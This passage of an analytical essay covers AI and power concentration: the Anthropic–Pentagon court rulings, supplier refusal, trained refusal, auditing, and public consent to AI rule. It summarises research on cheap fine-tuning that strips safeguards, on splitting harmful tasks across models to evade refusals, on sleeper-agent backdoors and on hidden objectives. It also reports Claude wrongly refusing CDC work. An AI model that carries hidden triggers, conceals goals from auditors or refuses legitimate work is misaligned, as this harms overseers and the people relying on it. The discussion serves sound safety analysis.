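On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person", so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic was hostile. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that an overly restricted model might shut down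 in the middle of an operation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Whitford (2026) reported, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach".

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but the two courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the majority thought it made the designation because the company refused a contract term. Lin left open, as Guariglia notes, whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are themselves protected speech. Currently, a company has better legal protection when it criticises the government than when it refuses the government's terms. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban.

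Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

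The courts showed that they can overrule a president, but also that they work slowly and are reluctant to interfere during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing military procurement during a conflict. When the judges finally ruled, the Pentagon was five days from its deadline for ending all work with Anthropic.

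Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance. Courts can rule only when someone sues, and people watched in secret rarely know they have a case. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

### Suppliers who say yes

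OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. It said it had kept similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons while accepting all lawful uses. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard a few days earlier. Something similar happened in 2018, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after its employees protested, and other companies took over the work.

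A government needs thousands of soldiers, so it has a problem if a tenth of them refuse. But it may need only one AI supplier, whose software it can copy onto every machine. Suppose five companies sell equally good systems, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing an improper demand, whatever the others do. The chance that all five refuse is about 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if there were a single supplier. More competition therefore makes it easier for a government that has been refused by one company to find another that will comply.

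Refusal can still cause delays. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude, which suggests that it couldn't do so immediately. That is too long for someone attempting a coup this week, but a government that plans to expand surveillance over several years can easily wait.

The suppliers would have much more influence if they all insisted on the same exclusions. They face the same problem as the students and their professor, since the first company to refuse loses the contract to one that accepts. Their employees might help solve it. Staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' rival. Companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, who could discourage a company from taking a contract by threatening to resign. The researchers' influence will shrink if AI takes over more of their work.

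### When the company is the danger

Relying on companies to restrain governments also assumes that the companies won't abuse power themselves. Forethought considered a company executive the most likely person to build hidden loyalties into a widely used AI system. The Pentagon's lawyers raised a similar risk, arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude before delivering it. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with a rival's model therefore does little to remove the risk.

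A small example of what an operator can do came in 2022, when Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said he didn't want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he was right, he made a decision about another country's war that neither its government nor his own could easily overrule.

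In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Two months later, users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, which xAI said it hadn't intended. Users caught both problems quickly because they could read Grok's answers. Far fewer people would be checking a system that planned police patrols for a single ministry.

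A company that runs a model on its own computers has more power over its customers than Anthropic had over the Pentagon. It can read what customers ask, change the model or cut them off. That power would make the company's refusal more effective if a government tried to misuse the system, but it would also help an executive who wanted to misuse it.

Company leaders can also work closely with the officials they are supposed to restrain. In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel to advise on future military technology. Its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued over its secrecy, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026), and on 23 November a judge ordered the panel's records preserved. The suit is unresolved, and nobody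 has shown that the panel did anything improper. But executives who help plan military purchases have less reason to object to how the military uses their products.

### Models trained to refuse

AI developers could instead train their models to refuse. Anthropic's constitution, its January 2026 description of how Claude should behave, makes the same point as La Boétie, that tyrants need helpers. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, as some of those people would have, even if Anthropic itself asks. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and force, whether elections and courts can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society is one of a few things Claude should never do, whatever the argument.

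OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, covers this issue in less detail. It rules out using the company's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life. Developers and users can't override its highest-level rules, but OpenAI writes those rules and can change them.

Training AI to refuse orders has one advantage over relying on human refusal. A soldier who wants to disobey has to guess whether the others will join him, but copies of the same model tend to respond alike. If one copy reliably refused to fire on a crowd, ten thousand would probably refuse too, without any need to coordinate. This uniformity is also a serious weakness, because anyone who can retrain the model can change every copy's behaviour at once.

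Retraining can be very cheap. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of an OpenAI model by training it on ten examples of harmful answers, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Companies have since become more careful about what customers may train their models to do, but those precautions don't bind the companies themselves or a government that has its own copy of a model. Anthropic also trains Claude not to resist correction or retraining by the company. That is sensible while nobody can be sure that a model's values are good, but it lets Anthropic remove the refusal. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

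Older models were also worse than people at refusing. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants ask either a human or an AI model to report die rolls for them, with higher numbers earning more money. When participants asked for outright cheating, the models complied much more often than the humans. Forbidding the models to cheat reduced the cheating, but a person who wants to cheat has no reason to add that instruction. Developers train models harder against serious crimes, so the gap may be smaller for requests to help with a coup than for requests to lie about dice.

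Published tests rarely cover seizures of power, and such a test would be difficult to design. If a model refuses a user who announces a coup, that is weak evidence that it would refuse to help with a real one, because a competent plotter wouldn't announce it. He could ask one copy of the model to draft a statement about public order, another to schedule troop transport, and a third to list the officers on leave. Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can split harmful tasks this way, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a capable model and the rest to a weaker one that doesn't refuse. Human clerks also see only part of a plan, but they talk to each other and may notice tanks in the streets.

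A better test would give models ordinary office work for a simulated ministry over several weeks, with evidence of a coup scattered through many files. Half of the simulations should instead involve a similar-looking but lawful response to a real emergency, such as a terrorist attack. The model would have to refuse to help with the coup but keep working during the emergency. Testers should also repeat the exercise after someone with authority over the model has tried to train it not to refuse.

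The second half of that test matters because wrong refusals do harm too. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem. A mistaken refusal in a war or an epidemic could kill people. Katsas and Rao were already concerned about how unpredictable such models are when they heard the Anthropic case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

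The September ruling makes trained refusal harder to use as a safeguard in the American military. The majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it performing certain tasks. A model trained to refuse to help with a coup has such a restriction. By the court's reasoning, the Pentagon could exclude a company for training its models this way, though the court didn't forbid the training itself. If the Pentagon wanted this safeguard, it could require every supplier to include it and test it before deployment. Commanders would then know in advance what the model would refuse, which would answer much of Katsas's concern.

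### Who could remove the other safeguards

Having several AI suppliers protects better against a company than against a government. If an executive secretly made his company's systems loyal to him, the government could use a rival's systems to check for this and defend itself. With only one supplier, nobody else would have comparable tools. But a government can exclude some suppliers, as one did with Anthropic, and companies can buy their rivals. Either would speed up the concentration that Forethought warned about.

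There is some evidence that outside auditors could find hidden loyalties in an AI system. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only question the model and failed to find it. Auditors therefore need access to a model's internal workings and training data, which a company can easily withhold and a government can forbid by classifying the system.

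Even with full access to a model, auditors may miss hidden behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour from their largest models. A conspirator could choose a much more obscure trigger than a date. Auditors also need to check the model that is in use, because a clean report on one version doesn't cover a copy that someone altered later.

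The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude before using it. Its lawyers argued that testing did not remove the risk, and if they are right, auditors working for the public will struggle too. Auditors could reduce the problem by having the company record every change to a model and get each one approved by several people, including some from outside the company. That would stop a lone executive from changing the model, but not a government that ordered all the approvers to agree.

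A legislature, unlike a supplier or an auditor, can set limits that bind the government whoever sells it the software. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is its own policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it. If Congress put that rule and a ban on AI-enabled mass surveillance into law, a president would need Congress to repeal them in a public vote. His party might have the votes, but the public would at least learn that he wanted to remove the limits.

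A president who can't repeal a law may be able to keep Congress from learning that he has broken it. The law that Lin considered requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees when he excludes a supplier. Hegseth sent the letters, but they didn't describe what milder measures he had considered. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that Trump has also directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks for information about their work, and to work with the White House on those requests. Contractors are among the few outsiders who know how an agency has set up its AI systems. Congress could require these systems to keep records that officials can't delete, and give its own technical staff the right to inspect them without going through the White House.

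## Whether people would accept control by AI, and whether that would be consent

If suppliers, courts and legislators all failed to stop a government from ruling through AI, the public could still resist, but might not want to. Many already approve of digital systems that watch people and penalise misconduct, and some tell pollsters they would let AI make policy.

### Who approves of social credit

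China's social credit systems record how people and firms behave, and reward or penalise them for it. A company might waive the deposit on a rented bicycle for a customer who pays her bills, while a national blacklist bars people who ignore court-ordered debts from planes and high-speed trains. Most of these systems depend more on ordinary records than on AI, but they give some idea of how people react to being monitored and judged in this way.

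Kostka (2019) surveyed about 2,200 internet users across China for *China’s Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*. Eighty per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved, according to *China’s social credit systems are highly popular* by MERICS, a German research institute on China. Wealthier, better-educated, urban and older people were the most enthusiastic.

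Their reasons were mostly practical. *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?*, an article by the survey's author for the German political foundation FES, reports that three quarters of respondents thought Chinese society had a trust problem and that social credit would be a good way to tackle it. A parent who worries about contaminated baby milk, for example, may want dishonest manufacturers to lose their licences. She can want rules enforced on firms that could harm her without wanting a government she can't remove.

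Fear may have inflated the 80 per cent approval of social credit, as MERICS acknowledges. Good Authority reports that in-depth interviews produced similar answers, which reassured the researchers that people were not lying. But people who hide their opinions in an online survey are unlikely to reveal them to an interviewer. If fear inflated approval by 24 to 29 points, as the list experiments suggested it did for support of Xi Jinping, slightly more than half of respondents would still approve.

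About 43 per cent of respondents lived in a place where the local government was running a social credit pilot, but only 11 per cent of those people knew it. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) surveyed 750 college students in three regions and told some of them how the government could use social credit for repression. This reduced support by 12 per cent, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Telling students that the system helps maintain social order did not raise support, perhaps because they had heard it before. Only 2.8 per cent of 650 reports in state media included anything negative.

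Most of the support therefore remained, but the students had only read about repression. Someone whose brother lost his job over a petition might react more strongly. A study by Chuncheng Liu, described in SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, found less support for social credit among Communist Party members and others with ties to the government. They may expect extra scrutiny without having enough power to avoid it. University of Rhode Island's *PSC Professors examine public support for China’s social credit system* (2026) reports that Chinese people's views also depend on which behaviour the system monitors and how the media present it.

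Resignation could also explain some of the approval. Most of Kostka's respondents assumed that the intelligence services could already read their data. Someone who believes this has little privacy left to lose, so she may welcome a system that at least catches swindlers. She is comparing social credit with the surveillance she already lives under, and might have answered differently if she had more privacy to begin with.

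### Cameras, lawmakers and AI

Acceptance of facial recognition varies widely between countries. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, using samples that resembled each country's internet users. Freie Universität Berlin's *The End of Anonymity?* reports that the survey covered about 6,500 people and that 67 per cent in China, 47 per cent in the United States and 38 per cent in Germany welcomed or accepted the technology. These figures combine welcoming the technology with accepting it, and the difference matters here because a person can accept a camera outside her flat only because she can't do anything about it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019), nearly half of the British public thought people should be able to opt out of facial recognition or that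 it should require their consent first.

Polls about handing government to AI seem to contradict each other. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* surveyed 1,496 likely American voters under 40 in autumn 2025. It found that 41 per cent supported giving AI government power and 49 per cent opposed it. Thirty-six per cent would let AI determine people's rights, and 35 per cent would let it control the world's largest militaries.

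Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Around half thought it should have no part in these decisions.

Age and wording each explain some of the gap. Rasmussen asked about taking power from "most human lawmakers", in a question that began "If AI continues to improve" (The Washington Times, 2025). Respondents who despise Congress could say yes without thinking much about what would replace it. Rutgers asked about specific decisions that respondents could imagine someone making about them. The Rasmussen poll's sponsor, the Heartland Institute, campaigns for free markets and presented the result as alarming.

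A similar gap appears within a single survey, where differences between samples can't explain it. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs international consultations on AI, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries. About 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4 per cent chose a human who does so. Half wanted an AI that helps them understand the issues but leaves the decision to them. Two thirds said AI should never set the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people.

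The participants were mostly young and comfortable with technology, which ought to have made them more willing to delegate. The 37 per cent figure is not stable, since the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports 58 per cent for a similar question about local representatives. But people can think someone would make better decisions than they or their representatives do and still not want that person in charge.

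Other studies also find that people prefer AI that advises to AI that decides. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan. Both groups preferred AI that helps members of parliament to AI that replaces them, and the British were especially opposed to replacement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that participants in a 2020 German experiment consistently saw fully autonomous decisions by AI as illegitimate. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries it studied, which included China as well as democracies. Policing was one of the uses of AI that respondents considered.

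Trust in AI can also depend on who is in power. The Rutgers researchers found that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45 per cent of Republicans. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent for Democrats and 56 per cent for Republicans. Americans' opinions of strong leaders shifted in much the same way when the presidency changed hands.

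### Control that grows without force

People who would refuse to hand over power in a single vote might still give it up a little at a time. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French aristocrat Alexis de Tocqueville feared that citizens of a democracy would become absorbed in their families and comforts and leave everything else to the state. The state's power over them would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would provide for their needs, manage their affairs and settle their inheritances, until it could spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

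Tocqueville compared this power to a parent who wants to keep his children from growing up. It would rarely force anyone to do anything, but its many small rules would wear people down until they no longer tried to act for themselves. He thought people in his time wanted both to be led and to stay free, and tried to have both by electing their guardians. Every few years they would choose a master and then go back to obeying. He doubted that people who had lost the habit of running their own affairs would choose well.

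AI could do far more of people's thinking for them than any government office in Tocqueville's France. Suppose a woman lets an assistant choose her insurance, then her children's school, and finally her vote. It chooses well each time and saves her an evening. After ten years she may be unable to say why she supports her party, although nobody has forced or deceived her.

The growth of the welfare state is evidence against Tocqueville. Danes pay some of the highest taxes in the world and receive care, schooling and pensions in return, yet turnout in their 2022 general election was 84 per cent. People with fewer worries may have more time for politics, and the woman with the assistant might use her free evenings to join the school board. But an assistant that picks her candidate makes a decision that a pension leaves to her, so the Danish example is only partly reassuring. It would be more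 reassuring if people mainly used AI to help them understand an issue before deciding it themselves, as half of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants wanted to.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different route, by which people lose influence even if they remain alert and active. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. AI could remove the need for that work, just as it could remove a ruler's need for soldiers or taxpayers. But the paper describes a gradual process that needs no plot by a dictator or by the AI. Firms and governments replace people to avoid falling behind competitors that do.

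Kulveit and colleagues expect the early stages to look attractive. Crime and petty corruption might fall, public services might improve, and elections would continue. Politicians would still sign the laws, but AI systems would draft them, explain what they meant and carry them out. Obvious remedies could make matters worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could eat, but they would depend on the government's payments. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the politicians meant to restrain them.

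Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, and he expects serious conflict before any smooth decline could be completed. There are some early signs of this resistance. The share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers, and 59 per cent want strict regulation.

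Votes may also give people more influence than Kulveit and colleagues allow. Retired people do little paid work, but in many democracies they have kept generous pensions, largely because they vote. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and the officials who count its votes and carry out the results are voters themselves. The disagreement is about whether votes would still influence a government that no longer needed voters for anything else.

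Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but resistance might achieve little once strikes no longer hurt anyone. Resistance could also weaken over time if people come to like a restriction once they think it is permanent, as in the experiment on speed limits.

### When people want what they can get

Whether acceptance counts as consent depends partly on how it arose. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that people form adaptive preferences, like the fox's distaste for the grapes it can't reach, without noticing, because wanting what they can't have is unpleasant. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning. A woman who moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city may have learned something, but if her preference reverses every time she moves, she is probably adapting to wherever she is. He proposed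 that we need not suspect a want of being adaptive if the person was free to do otherwise.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry region of southern India. Their village had no reliable clean water, but they had apparently felt no anger about it and didn't think their conditions were unhealthy. After a government programme taught them about health and their rights, they began demanding clean water and electricity. Nussbaum concluded that a government can't judge how well it treats people just by asking if they are satisfied.

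This idea is dangerous because it lets an observer dismiss any answer she dislikes. Everyone's wants, including the observer's, depend partly on what is available. A ruler can use the same argument to claim that people only want elections because foreign propaganda has confused them. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan objected to treating women who live under restrictive customs as dupes. She discussed veiled women in a secluded religious community in Delhi. Many disliked parts of the custom but valued the standing it gave them, and they could explain the bargain they had made.

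Narayan's objection is a good reason not to overrule people, but Nussbaum's example doesn't require overruling anyone. The village women got information and a chance to ask for something better, and then said for themselves that they wanted clean water. Anyone who suspects that a preference is adaptive should therefore test the conditions in which people formed it, whatever the preference is.

### Ten years under an AI-run order

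Suppose that ten years ago a government put an AI system in charge of the police, the courts and welfare payments. The system also selects the news people see and answers their questions about politics. Crime has halved, payments arrive on time, and 85 per cent of people say in an anonymous survey that they approve. Whether they have consented depends partly on whether they could have learned of reasons to disapprove, whether they could leave, and whether they could reverse the arrangement.

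They probably couldn't have learned otherwise. If the system wrongly jailed 20,000 people last year, a citizen would hear about it only from a victim's family, and might believe the system's explanation instead. Unblocking foreign news might not be enough either, because people have little reason to look for information they have never missed. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment that gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past censorship. Nearly half never used them, and access alone had little effect on what students knew. Students whom the researchers also encouraged to read foreign news kept reading it afterwards and became more critical of the government.

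The system might also have talked people into approving. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, revised from a June preprint) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. This advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which suggests that it was more persuasive because it made more claims. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were very poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up.

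Most of the effect faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. So if a ruler arranged one such conversation with every citizen, little of the effect would remain the following year. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys and gave about 15 minutes of attention to a stranger's messages. A whole population wouldn't do that, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

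On the other hand, those participants went back to hearing other opinions, while the people in the example have heard from one source for ten years. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people stop listening. The study makes it plausible that an AI system could change some minds in such a country, but it doesn't show how many of the 85 per cent the system would have persuaded. Leaving out any mention of the 20,000 prisoners may have persuaded more people than any argument did.

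The second test is whether people can leave. An open border would help, but not much if emigrating ends a citizen's income from the state. She could also opt out in part, by asking for a human judge or official to decide her case. If both options are easy and few people take them, that is some evidence of consent. Otherwise, her staying is no more evidence of consent than it was for Hume's man on the ship.

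The third question is whether people can reverse the arrangement. A law that lets voters switch the system off isn't enough if nobody remembers how to run a court or a benefits office without it. A country that wanted to keep the choice open would have to go on training judges and clerks, even if it hoped never to need them. The ability to reverse the arrangement also protects people who were children when the system was introduced and never agreed to it.

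Being consulted can feel like having this power. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of policy issues, then showed those experiences to others alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored this display thought the decisions were more legitimate, even though every participant saw decisions that went against their wishes. Fulay hopes such tools will strengthen democracy, and they may, but a ruler who ignored everyone's views could also use them to make decisions seem legitimate.

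The population in the example fails the first test, so its approval is weak evidence of consent, however sincere it is. If critics had always been free to publish and campaign, but nobody could leave or vote the system out, the 85 per cent would probably like the arrangement for good reasons. They still wouldn't have consented to it, because refusing would have made no difference, and the other 15 per cent would be living under it against their will. Raz might still accept that the system had authority where it helped people act better on their own reasons, since his account doesn't rest on consent.

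Ordinary democracies don't pass every test either. Few people can easily move to another country, and many voters are badly informed. But voters can dismiss their government, which partly makes up for these failings. Being able to reverse a choice in this way seems the most important of the three tests, because people who learn the truth late can still act on it, though it helps little if they never learn the truth.

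### An experiment with a way out

A democratic country that planned to automate its housing benefit could find out how much of the approval was real. It could introduce the same AI system in eighty towns and randomly choose forty of them to receive three additional measures. In those forty towns, independent reporters would receive the system's full record of errors and publish what they found. Claimants could transfer to a human official at any time, without a penalty or a longer wait. After three years, each of the forty towns would hold a binding secret vote on whether to keep the system.

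Researchers would ask the same anonymous question about approval in all eighty towns before the vote. If approval was about as high in the forty open towns as in the others, and most claimants there stayed with the AI and most residents voted to keep it, people would have shown that they accepted it. If approval was much lower in the open towns, some of the approval elsewhere would have come from ignorance or having no alternative. The human service would have to be as fast as the AI, because otherwise a claimant who needed rent money by Friday would choose the AI whatever she thought of it.

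The researchers should report separately on people whom the system had wrongly refused, since a satisfied majority could easily outvote them. They should also repeat the vote three years later, after some towns had lived without the system and could compare. Even then, the experiment would cover only one public service in a country with a free press, where nobody would lose their liberty by losing the vote. For a closed society, the best available evidence might come from privately asking emigrants who have lived under both systems, and are free to return, which one they would choose for their children.
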